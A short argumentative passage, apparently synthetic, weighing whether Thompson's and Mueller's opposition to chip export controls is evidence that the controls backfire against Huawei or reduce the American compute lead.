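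Thompson and Mueller oppose the controls without having a financial stake in Nvidia's sales. Their agreement with Nvidia adds little evidence that the controls backfire, because neither separately measures Huawei's output or the American lead in compute. Mueller would also object to the controls for reasons that don't depend on who is ahead, so his opposition isn't evidence that the controls have reduced that lead.
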